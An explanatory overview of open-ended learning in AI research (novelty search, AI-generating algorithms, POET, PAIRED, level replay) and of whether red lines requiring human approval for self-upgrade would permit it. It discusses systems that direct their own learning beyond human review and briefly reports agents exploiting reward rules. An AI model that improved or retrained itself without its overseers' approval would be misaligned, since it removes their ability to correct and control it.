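# Open-ended learning as a route to general AI, and whether limits on machine learning can permit it

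## What is open-endedness in AI research?

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. The usual example is biological evolution, which has kept producing new kinds of organism for several billion years. Human science and technology are another example. In AI research, open-endedness is also the name of a field whose researchers try to write open-ended programs. Some of them think such programs are the most likely route to general AI, meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks.

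Two programs that learn to solve mazes show how open-endedness differs from ordinary machine learning. In the first, a researcher draws a maze and trains a simulated robot on it. The maze never changes, and training ends once the robot reaches the goal. The second program makes its own mazes. Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2017 as minimal criterion coevolution, and *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes how it works. A population of mazes evolves alongside a population of robots, and a member of either can reproduce only if it meets a minimum standard that depends on the other population. The mazes become more complex, the robots evolve to solve them, and each new maze gives a new kind of robot the chance to evolve.

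### Basic terms

The robot in both cases is an agent, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its training environment is the world where it practises, here a simulated maze. It chooses actions using a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which change as the agent learns.

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores its actions, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Evolutionary search repeatedly tests a population of candidates, selects some and copies them with small random changes. Most evolutionary algorithms select candidates using a fitness function, which scores how close each one comes to an objective the researcher chose in advance.

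A curriculum is a sequence of tasks, usually from easy to hard, on which an agent trains. A person can write the curriculum, or a program can produce it during training. An environment generator is the part of a system that creates the tasks or worlds. In Brant and Stanley's program, the generator is the evolving population of mazes.

Older open-ended programs had no good way to tell an interesting novelty from a pointless one. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that foundation models can help, because their training data contain a lot of information about what people find interesting. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and then reuse for many purposes. A search could use such a model to propose variations on earlier results and to pick out the promising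 ones.

Whatever an open-ended system puts out is an artifact: a design, a program, a trained agent, a task or a proof. Whether the artifacts count as new and learnable depends on who is looking. Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new and learn nothing from any of them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand the designs and find nothing new in them. For a student of aerospace engineering the designs are both new and instructive, so for the student the system is open-ended. Lisa Soros, a researcher in the field, has put the same idea more simply: the observer is surprised, but the surprise makes sense in retrospect. (Hughes and colleagues also give a formal definition, which rests on how well the observer can predict the next artifact.)

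### Origins in artificial life

The idea of open-endedness came from artificial life, a field in which researchers build lifelike systems in software. Early researchers wanted to know why evolution on Earth seems to keep producing new forms of life, and whether a computer could do the same. Many of them built small artificial worlds whose inhabitants had no goal beyond surviving and reproducing. In Tierra, a well-known example, Thomas Ray wrote a single program that could copy itself and let its descendants compete for space in a shared computer memory. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) recounts how parasites evolved in Tierra, and then hyperparasites, in an arms race that nobody had programmed.

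Avida, Polyworld and Geb were other worlds of this kind. Researchers hoped that complexity would eventually explode in one of them, as it did among animals in the Cambrian period. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics" to measure how open-ended such a world was, and Geb, which Alastair Channon built, passed at the highest level. Stanley and colleagues found this unsatisfying. Anyone watching could see creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest happened. The gap between these worlds and nature was obvious, so either the measurements or the worlds were missing something.

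They suspect that part of the trouble is that judging innovation is subjective. Bicycle gears look like a real innovation only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them. On this view, any measure of innovation needs some point of view, which is one reason later definitions include an observer.

### Novelty search and stepping stones

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed pursuing open-endedness without an artificial world. They reasoned that if an open-ended system is simply one that keeps producing new forms, a program can search for new forms directly, in any domain. They acknowledged that this differed from the more common view, in which the new forms also had to be useful adaptations.

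One argument for open-ended search is that rewarding progress toward a distant goal can keep a search from reaching it. The search has to pass through intermediate results, called stepping stones, that often look nothing like the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap, so a person has to push them together first to get free. A fitness function that rewarded distance between the fingers would penalize this necessary step. Researchers call such problems deceptive.

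The traditional remedy is a hand-made curriculum. For example, a simulated two-legged robot falls over at every attempt, so the fitness function doesn't measure any improvement in how it swings its legs. Researchers have dealt with this by first suspending the robot from a string. But the designer of such a curriculum must know the stepping stones beforehand, which Lehman and Stanley argue may be impossible for ambitious goals.

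Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a measure of difference. The researcher first decides what counts as a behaviour. In the maze experiments it is the place where the robot ends up. After each trial the program compares that behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive, a permanent store of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

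ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the difference between two behaviours. A robot gets a low score if it stops in a crowded corner and a high score if it stops where few others have been. High scorers reproduce, and any candidate that scores above a threshold also enters the archive. Closeness to the goal does not affect selection, and the program checks for success only to determine when to stop.

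Novelty search keeps an archive that discourages it from returning to places it has already visited, so it doesn't wander at random. Its discoveries also come in a rough order. A robot can bump into walls in only so many ways, and once the search has used those up, a robot has to avoid a wall to score. Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so that more complicated behaviour becomes possible as the simple kinds run out.

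They tested the idea on a maze with dead ends that lead close to the goal. They ran NEAT 40 times under each of three selection rules, with up to 250,000 trials per run. NEAT solved the maze in 3 runs when the rule rewarded robots for ending near the goal, in 4 when selection was random, and in 39 with novelty search, which took about 35,000 trials on average. On an easier maze, goal-directed search and novelty search both always succeeded, but goal-directed search took about three times as many trials. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports a similar comparison by other researchers, in which goal-directed search never solved the hard maze.

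The result is striking, though Lehman and Stanley had chosen a maze in which the obvious objective misleads. When they removed two of the outer walls, so that a robot could wander out into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the goal-directed version. Outside the walls, a robot can always end up somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had therefore depended on limits that people set, namely the walls and the decision to count only the final position as behaviour. The method also does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, and Lehman and Stanley suggested using an ordinary objective to refine promising results.

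### The grand challenge of 2017

In their 2017 essay, Stanley, Lehman and Soros presented open-endedness to a general technical readership as a grand challenge comparable to AI itself, but one almost nobody had heard of. They suggested thinking of evolution on Earth as a single run of an algorithm. An ordinary machine learning program ends when it solves its problem or fails, but evolution has kept going, and human intelligence is one of its many products. They wrote that open-endedness could therefore be a path to AI, or even the only one. They also thought the process might be easier to program than its results, because a brain has trillions of connections while the rules that gave rise to it may be fairly short.

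That last point is a conjecture, and the essay acknowledges that the field had few results to support it. No program had come near the inventiveness of nature. Novelty search and its descendants stopped producing anything interesting within days because researchers ran them in domains that were too small. For example, a robot that has been everywhere in a maze can still trace endless new, jittery paths, but they would interest nobody.

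According to Stanley and colleagues, these methods lacked a way to create new problems as well as new solutions. Trees were a solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made it possible for giraffes to evolve. Brant and Stanley's mazes were an early attempt to get the same effect in software. Stanley and colleagues suggested that with enough computing power and a billion years, the program might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them. They were unsure whether even this would count as open-endedness in the fullest sense.

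Machine learning researchers were already automating parts of their own work, such as the design of neural networks, when Ecoffet and two colleagues wrote that this could lead to a search that runs its own AI research programme. The search would try many ideas whose value nobody can judge in advance. Jeff Clune, one of the three, had earlier proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn how to produce general AI.

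### Who directs the learning?

This ambition conflicts with some proposals for restricting AI. The conflict is about who decides what a system learns.

In system-directed learning, the system selects what to learn next and learns from the result without a person deciding either step. One example is AdA, an agent that Hughes and colleagues discuss. It trains in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, far too many for anyone to review. The training procedure prioritizes the tasks the agent is likely to learn most from and updates the agent's weights based on the results.

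In operator-approved learning, a responsible person approves the task, the data or the update before it takes effect. The two-legged robot on its string is an example if a researcher watches it move and decides when it is ready to train without support. Software still makes each change to the weights, as it does for AdA, but the robot goes on to the next task only when a person agrees. Many cases lie in between. People designed the space of tasks from which AdA's training procedure chooses, and one could argue that they approved all 25 billion variants at once.

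Researchers in open-endedness have reasons to want a system to direct its own learning. Hughes and colleagues hold that a system open-ended enough to become superhuman will eventually have to learn which data to learn from. In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution, one of which was that individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world, although Stanley has since relaxed that condition. And if Lehman and Stanley are right that people cannot recognise stepping stones in advance, a person who approves only the steps that seem to lead somewhere will reject many useful ones, much as a fitness function does. Someone who checked only for danger would not necessarily do the same.

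Some proposed restrictions use human approval as the test. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers from Western countries and China signed a statement following a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Other proposals use a different test. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on AI smarter than any human and beyond human control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His ban would limit what a system can do rather than how it learns.

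How much of the research could continue under such rules depends partly on why its advocates would rather generate general AI than design it, how their systems come up with tasks and goals, what those systems have achieved, and whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended. It also depends on how far anyone can control an open-ended system, what each proposal would forbid, and whether people could approve what such a system learns without ending its open-endedness.

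## Why generate general AI instead of designing it?

Most AI researchers work on one component of intelligence at a time, such as memory or attention. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, called this the "manual" path to general AI and proposed an alternative. His alternative was the AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would find the components itself. (He also described a third path, copying animal brains in detail, but thought it unlikely to be the fastest.)

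### The manual path

The manual path has two phases. In the first, researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence. A typical machine learning paper introduces one block or improves an existing one, such as a new kind of memory or a better rule for adjusting a network's weights. Clune listed more than fifty candidates and warned that the list was far from complete. Nobody knows how many blocks are missing, or which version of each is right.

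In the second phase, someone has to combine the blocks into a working machine. Clune thought this would be extremely hard and that researchers rarely discussed it. There are too many possible combinations to try them all. Even if the only choice were whether to include each block, thirteen blocks would allow about 8,000 machines, and fifty would allow more than 10¹⁵. The blocks also affect one another, so a block that works well in one machine may fail in another. If a machine with hundreds of learned parts performs badly, engineers will struggle to find the part at fault, because each part is hard to understand even on its own. The most ambitious attempts Clune knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks, and their designers could not test what every block contributed.

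Clune also saw a social obstacle. Science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, while the second phase might need a very large team working for years, as in the Apollo programme. In 2019 even DeepMind and OpenAI mostly ran smaller teams on separate projects, though he acknowledged that this could change.

### The record of learned components

Clune begins his case for generating general AI with the history of machine learning. Researchers often start by programming a system by hand. When that proves too hard, they design some components and let an algorithm learn how to use them. Eventually they have enough data and computing power for an algorithm to learn the whole system, which usually performs better and is easier to apply to new problems.

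Computer vision is Clune's clearest example. Early hand-written vision programs worked poorly. Researchers then designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and trained a program to recognise objects from them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features too, and did better. Speech recognition and translation followed a similar course. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the tools of machine learning as well. By 2019, programs that search for network designs had already beaten human designers on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition.

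The record is good evidence that learning replaces hand design where researchers can measure success. An image classifier is right or wrong about each picture, so a program can compare versions by their scores. Clune himself pointed out that general intelligence has no comparable score, and the trend alone does not show how learning would work without one.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune also argued that the approach has already worked once. Like Stanley and colleagues, he regarded evolution as a simple algorithm that had produced the human mind. He therefore called learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work".

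Evolution proves that such a process is possible, but not that anyone could get enough computing power to run one. Clune acknowledged that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Shulman and Bostrom examined such evolutionary arguments in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). According to the AI Alignment Forum page *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, they argued that matching the computation behind the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's Law. If computing power doubled every two years, a century would multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

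Clune replies that an AI-GA would not have to repeat evolution in full. Researchers would work out which ingredients made evolution so productive and build simplified versions of them, which he predicted would save orders of magnitude of computation. He may be right, but it matters a great deal whether the saving is a factor of a thousand or 10¹⁵. We can't tell which from evolution on Earth, because it is an example only of the process without these simplifications.

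Shulman and Bostrom also describe an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as we do. Our own existence therefore tells us little about how often such a process works, and a copy of early Earth might fail to produce intelligence nearly every time. Shulman and Bostrom try to rescue the argument using the timing of events in evolutionary history and traits that evolved more than once. A trait that evolved several times independently is less likely to have depended on a rare accident.

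### The three pillars

In ordinary machine learning, people choose the network's architecture (how its parts connect), the algorithm it learns by, and the environment or data it learns from. An AI-GA would learn all three. Clune called these the three pillars of the approach and thought general AI should result if researchers could get them all to work well.

Each pillar involves two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network learns a task. In the outer loop, another process repeatedly changes the conditions for that learning so that later networks learn better. On Earth, evolution was the outer loop and an animal's learning during its life was the inner one. The outer loop can be slow and wasteful as long as it yields something that learns quickly. Clune objected to people calling AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach" because the outer loop could use several methods other than evolutionary search.

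The first pillar is meta-learning architectures, which means searching automatically for good network designs. Petroski Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, searched for a network to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Their program designed two modules with five nodes each. For every node it chose two inputs and two operations from a list of eleven, then stacked copies of the modules into a full network. People had written the list of operations and the stacking plan, so although the search found a good arrangement, it could not have invented a new kind of building block.

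The second pillar is meta-learning the learning algorithms, or "learning to learn". One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), keeps a standard learning rule and searches for the starting weights that let it learn a new task fastest. Another kind of meta-learning addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones. Clune and his colleagues trained networks in which some neurons control how much other parts of the network can learn, so the network can protect an old skill while it learns a new one. With a version called ANML, they trained a network on 600 tasks in sequence.

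Meta-learning still requires a person to choose the range of tasks. The third pillar, generating learning environments, would automate that choice. Clune considered this pillar the least studied of the three and probably the hardest.

An AI-GA would still need some building blocks. Its designers might have to choose the kinds of neurons, for instance, or keep separate populations of agents in different environments. Clune hypothesized that researchers would need to find fewer such blocks than on the manual path, and that the blocks would be easier to combine.

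### Generating learning environments

Self-play is a partial version of the third pillar. An agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play has produced agents with superhuman strength at Go. But the game never changes, and Clune argued that no amount of self-play in Go would produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the learning algorithms in such systems were also designed by humans and stayed fixed.

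He and his colleagues had already built POET, a program that generates obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. It could change the hills, gaps and tree stumps on a course, but its encoding, the format in which it describes an environment, could not express a chess problem or a lake to swim across. Clune wanted an encoding that could express any possible learning environment, and called such an encoding Darwin Complete. The name comes from "Turing complete", a term for systems that can in principle carry out any computation.

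Clune proposed using a neural network as the encoding, since a recurrent network, which feeds its outputs back into itself, is Turing complete. His later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, added program code as a second option. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a system he worked on, writes its environments as code but is not yet Darwin Complete, because the programs must run in one physics simulator. The *OMNI-EPIC* paper suggests that allowing the system to download, modify or write any simulator it needs could remove this limit.

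An encoding that can express everything may be too large to search. Clune recognised this and suggested that confining the generator to worlds with realistic physics might work better. This would also make agents more likely to learn skills relevant to our world.

#### Generative Teaching Networks

His example of a Darwin Complete generator was the Generative Teaching Network, or GTN, a neural network that produces training data for other networks. Petroski Such and colleagues, including Clune, tested it mainly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Training works as follows:

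1. The GTN receives random numbers and a label, such as "seven", and turns them into an image.
2. A new student network trains on a set of these images.
3. The program tests the student on real handwritten digits.
4. It calculates, back through the student's entire training, how each weight in the GTN affected the test result.
5. It adjusts those weights so that the next student will do better, and starts again with a fresh student.

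In the best-performing version, the program also learned what order to present the images in. Each student trained on 4,096 generated images in 32 steps and became more accurate than students trained on real images for the same number of steps. Clune's essay describes this advantage as learning four times faster.

The generated images did not have to look like anything in particular. Clune described them as "completely unrecognizable". In the published experiment, that is true of the images the GTN generated to teach CIFAR-10, but many of the MNIST images are recognisable as digits, though unrealistic.

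The result shows that a program can learn to generate useful training data, but not that it can do without data from people, because step 3 tests every student on real, labelled digits. Petroski Such and colleagues suggest that the GTN compresses the real data, for example by combining several lessons in one image. They do not expect its students to beat students with unlimited training on the real images. They also used a GTN to generate an environment for an agent, but only for the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart.

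They then used the GTN to speed up their architecture search. The program picked 800 designs at random, trained each one briefly on generated images and selected the most promising. After full training on real data, the best design misclassified 3.84% of the test images. A random search that judged its candidates on real data found a design with nearly the same error, 3.88%, but took 10 days of graphics processor time, compared with 0.67 for the GTN search. Because both searches chose their candidates at random from a range of designs that people had laid out, the similar results suggest that this range was already good.

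#### What to reward a generator for

A GTN on MNIST has a clear goal, which is to teach students to read digits. An open-ended generator has no such goal, so its designers must find some other way to decide which environments are worth making. Clune called this a wide open question. His most promising idea was to reward an environment that meets two conditions:

- Agents that have trained in earlier environments learn to perform well in the new one faster than agents that start from scratch.
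- The agents still have something to learn there, so the environment is neither too easy nor too hard.

Suppose an agent has learned to navigate plain mazes and the generator proposes a maze with locked doors. The agent will probably master it sooner than a beginner would, but it still has to learn about keys, so the environment would earn a reward. Another plain maze would fail the second condition. A world with arbitrary rules unlike any the agent had seen would fail the first, because earlier training wouldn't help.

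Clune expected none of his ideas to work unchanged, and an example in his later lecture slides shows a gap in this one. An agent could keep learning more digits of pi, making progress indefinitely without ever learning anything interestingly new. The task would seem to pass both tests, since an agent that knows ten digits will reach twenty sooner than one that knows none. Clune now proposes asking a foundation model which tasks are interesting.

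### Does an AI-GA have to be open-ended?

Clune treated AI-GAs and open-ended algorithms as related but separate goals. Someone could give an AI-GA the task of passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge takes it for a person. Once the algorithm had produced a general AI that passed, it would have nothing left to optimise for and would halt, so it would have generated general AI without being open-ended. Conversely, a program that endlessly invented new kinds of music might be open-ended but never produce general AI.

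The distinction matters for restrictions on AI because banning only open-ended systems would allow an AI-GA built to stop once it reaches its target, and banning only attempts to build general AI would allow the endless composer.

But Clune doubted that a target task would be enough to reach general AI. The designers would first have to define intelligence and find a way to measure it. Even a good measure would not detect early progress. In an example he borrowed from Stanley and Lehman, nobody could breed bacteria into intelligent beings by selecting the best scorers on IQ tests, because they would all score zero. A measure can also mislead, as the distance to the goal did in Lehman and Stanley's maze. Target tasks may still work well when the agent has only a little to learn.

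For general AI he preferred the open-ended version, in which the algorithm would keep generating new environments and training agents to solve them. He expected that a general AI would eventually appear among the solutions. Nobody would have to define intelligence beforehand, because people would know general AI when they saw it. But unlike the Turing-test version, this process doesn't stop by itself, so somebody has to notice what the system has produced and decide whether to stop it.

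### Which path is faster?

Clune thought an AI-GA more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he described his uncertainty as high. Much depended on computing power that did not exist yet, and he wrote that he would have been far more confident if vastly more had become available overnight. The manual path uses computation more efficiently, so it might succeed before there is enough computing power to run an AI-GA. He also expected it to produce the more capable and useful systems in the near and middle term. He still wanted to shift substantial investment to AI-GAs, and argued that even a 1–5% chance of their producing general AI first would justify a corresponding share. He argued this even though he considered AI-GAs the more dangerous path.

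The biggest advances since then have come from large models trained on human data. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) credits foundation models with a "qualitative shift in generalization" across language, programming and mathematics. Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on self-improving algorithms as early as 1987, but according to the survey, researchers long had trouble scaling them up.

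This success does not clearly favour either path. People designed the basic architecture of large language models and their training algorithms, and the original training data came mainly from human writing. None of the three pillars was central to how these models were built. On the other hand, nobody had to build separate modules for grammar, factual knowledge and programming and then connect them. One large network learned all of these from data, as the history of computer vision would suggest.

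In 2019 Clune considered whether the manual path might need only a few building blocks. He argued that this would support his own approach, because learning everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-GA. His forecast is therefore hard to test, since a simple recipe designed by hand could count as a success for either side, depending on how much of the design people had to do.

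Clune later proposed combining the approaches. In his lecture slides, he says researchers can build AI-GAs "without a planet-sized computer" if they start from large human datasets. The idea builds on the 2019 essay, where he suggested giving an environment generator internet access so that it could draw on textbooks and videos. He has since described training on human data as a fourth pillar.

The example in Clune's slides is Video Pre-Training (VPT), a 2022 project on the video game Minecraft. One of its hardest tasks was making a diamond pickaxe, which takes a human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random has almost no chance of ever making one, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. The researchers instead collected about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. The videos don't record which buttons the players pressed,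 so they trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They then trained a second network to imitate the players. Starting from that network, reinforcement learning could produce agents that made diamond tools.

This partly answers the objection that the search would take too much computation, because a search that begins with human skills can skip many of the stages that took evolution so long. But it also makes evolution a weaker precedent, since evolution had no record of more intelligent beings to learn from. Evolution shows that a search can reach human intelligence from almost nothing, but not how far a search will get if it begins with what humans already know.

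Clune is now trying to find out commercially through Recursive Superintelligence, a company he says he co-founded in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. When it launched publicly in May 2026, the company had raised $650 million and described open-ended, self-improving AI as the "fastest path to superintelligence", without the uncertainty of the 2019 essay. It had not yet published any concrete technical results, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that the company is betting on AI systems that improve themselves by analysing their own performance, without human intervention.

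## How do systems invent their own tasks and goals?

An environment generator can make far more tasks than any agent could use, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Clune wanted the rule to favour tasks that build on an agent's earlier training but still leave it something to learn. POET, the program with the walking robot, applies this idea by checking an agent's score on each new obstacle course. Later systems estimate how much better the agent could have done, or use a language model to judge whether a task is interesting.

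### POET

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) keeps a list of obstacle courses and pairs each one with its own agent, a small neural network that controls the robot's legs. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started each run with one flat course and an untrained agent. From there the program repeats three steps, though it does the first and third only at intervals:

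1. It copies existing courses with small random changes, such as a higher stump or a wider gap, and adds the suitable ones to the list.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries the agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent beats the one already there, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

POET can create new courses from an existing one once the agent paired with that course scores at least 200 points on it, which is roughly enough to reach the end. It adds a new course to the list only if the agent copied from the parent course scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score suggests that the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher one that it is too easy. POET gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones, and it retires the oldest course when the list is full.

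Brant and Stanley's maze program filtered new mazes more strictly than POET does. It discarded any maze that no robot could solve straight away. POET keeps a course that no agent can finish yet, provided an agent gets far enough to suggest that training will help.

#### Comparison with direct training

The robot gains points by moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when an agent reached the far end with at least 230 points. To test whether agents needed the invented courses, they trained new agents from scratch, with the same method, on three hard courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores from five attempts at each were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the rugged one and 13.6 on the one with high stumps.

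These agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still. A fall loses 100 points, so stopping scores higher than a failed jump, and an agent that always stops never learns to jump. This is another case of the deception that Lehman and Stanley found in their maze.

A gradual curriculum would be a fairer comparison for POET. The researchers built one that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a chosen course, using as much computation as POET had used on that course. Agents trained this way often managed the easiest of the chosen courses but fell short on the harder ones. The hardest class, which the researchers called "extremely challenging", combined higher stumps and rougher ground than the standard version of this test with gaps at least twice as wide.

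POET solved no courses in the hardest class when it ran without transfers between courses. In normal runs, an agent from another course took over in about half of all replacement tests.

One transfer shows why this helps. On a flat course, an agent had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough. The offspring course had small stumps, and its agent kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training brought it to 349 points. The kneeling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. A person designing a curriculum for flat ground would probably not have included stumps.

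The comparisons are biased toward POET, however, because every target was a course it had already solved. They show that POET solved courses the other methods could not, but not that it would solve a course someone picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee that.

#### Enhanced POET

In the original program, a few numbers, including stump height and ground roughness, described each course. These numbers had maximum values, and Wang and colleagues warned that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty.

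*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, tracked progress by counting how many new courses a run had created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when compared against every agent so far, and some agent later solved it. The original POET stopped making progress after about 20,000 rounds. The numbers it used to define courses allowed only a few kinds of regular obstacle, and it had used up the interesting combinations.

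The new version uses a small neural network to describe each course. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Evolution can add parts to the network, so in theory it can draw any landscape. But the program no longer had a short list of numbers for judging how different two courses were.

To compare courses, the program runs every current and archived agent on each one and ranks the agents by score. Before ranking them, it clips very high and very low scores, because small differences among agents that all fail mean little. It then measures how different two courses are by how much their rankings differ. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps because it can step over them. This measure doesn't rely on features such as stumps or gaps, so it could work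 in other domains. On the old type of course, the program reached the same variety and difficulty with this measure as with the hand-made one, but needed about 82% more computation.

With both changes, POET kept producing new courses at an almost steady rate for 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because agents needed longer to learn the harder courses. The enhanced version had not run out of new courses when the experiments ended, but Wang and colleagues expected that it eventually would, because this robot could physically cross only a limited range of ground.

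The researchers also repeated the comparison with direct training, adding a second, widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Both algorithms could solve courses from early in a run but did much worse on later ones, with or without a gradual curriculum. This makes it less likely that the 2019 result was due to a weak training method.

### Choosing levels by regret

People who knew how the walking task was scored set POET's limits of 50 and 300 points, and another task would need different limits. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues replaced these limits with regret, a measure from decision theory.

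In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies a world with some settings left open, such as a room where walls can stand anywhere. An algorithm then chooses the settings to suit the agent. One complete set of choices is a level. The agent's return is the total reward it collects there, and its regret is the amount it missed out on:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching a goal, less the longer it takes, and nothing if it fails. A generator is considering three levels, with these invented returns:

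| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Maze with a detour | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled in on every side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that maximises regret, the gap between a perfect agent's score and the agent's own, picks the maze with the detour, where the agent could gain 0.60. The agent has almost nothing left to learn in the open room. It does worst on the level with the walled-in goal, but a perfect agent would also score nothing there, so the regret is zero.

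Other rules for choosing levels work less well. A random generator chooses each of these levels a third of the time, and walls placed at random rarely resemble a maze. A minimax generator, which minimises the agent's return, picks the impossible level.

#### PAIRED

For a new level, nobody knows the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together: a generator, an agent called the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and another called the antagonist, which serves as a comparison. Each round works as follows:

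1. The generator places the walls, the start and the goal.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. It trains the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the goal is out of reach, neither the agents nor the generator get any reward. If reaching the goal quickly earns more reward, the antagonist does best on easy levels. The generator therefore gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the generator has to find a harder one, so a curriculum forms without anyone designing it.

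Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. In the Labyrinth maze, agents trained by PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a minimax generator and none for those trained on random levels. In another, named Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each figure comes from 50 trials with only five training runs, so the percentages are uncertain. PAIRED's agents failed most trials, but they solved some mazes even though nobody had given the generator a description of a maze.

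They also compared PAIRED with a population of minimax generators and agents, used as a stand-in for POET. The stand-in did about as well as training on random levels. They describe it as lacking POET's filter against tasks that are too hard, so the result is weak evidence about POET itself.

PAIRED also has a mathematical guarantee. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the protagonist will have the smallest possible worst-case regret. If success and failure are also clearly distinct, and some way of acting would succeed on every solvable level, the protagonist will succeed on every solvable level. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together does not always reach an equilibrium.

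The estimate of regret can go wrong as well. If a level is solvable but too hard for both agents, it looks impossible and the generator gets no reward for it. The generator can also find levels that happen to suit the antagonist. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks of this kind in a car-racing game.

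#### Prioritised level replay

Another approach leaves the level generator unchanged and chooses which levels the agent should replay. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this method for games that can create a new level from any number. Before each attempt, the program chooses between an unseen level and an old one. Afterwards, it scores the level by how much the agent could still learn there.

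In the original method, the agent also learns to predict its own return during training, and this score is the average size of its prediction errors rather than regret. On a level at the edge of its ability, the agent succeeds only some of the time, so its predictions are often wrong. On an impossible level, it soon learns to predict failure, so its errors shrink and the level gets a low score.

The chance of replaying a level combines two parts:

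P(level) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(level) + ρ · P_C(level)

P_S depends on how the level's score ranks among the others. The level ranked r has a weight of (1/r)^(1/β), so a small β gives nearly all the weight to the top-ranked level. The program divides each weight by the total to get a probability. P_C is included because scores go out of date as the agent changes, and it grows with the time since the agent last played the level. The number ρ sets the balance between P_S and P_C.

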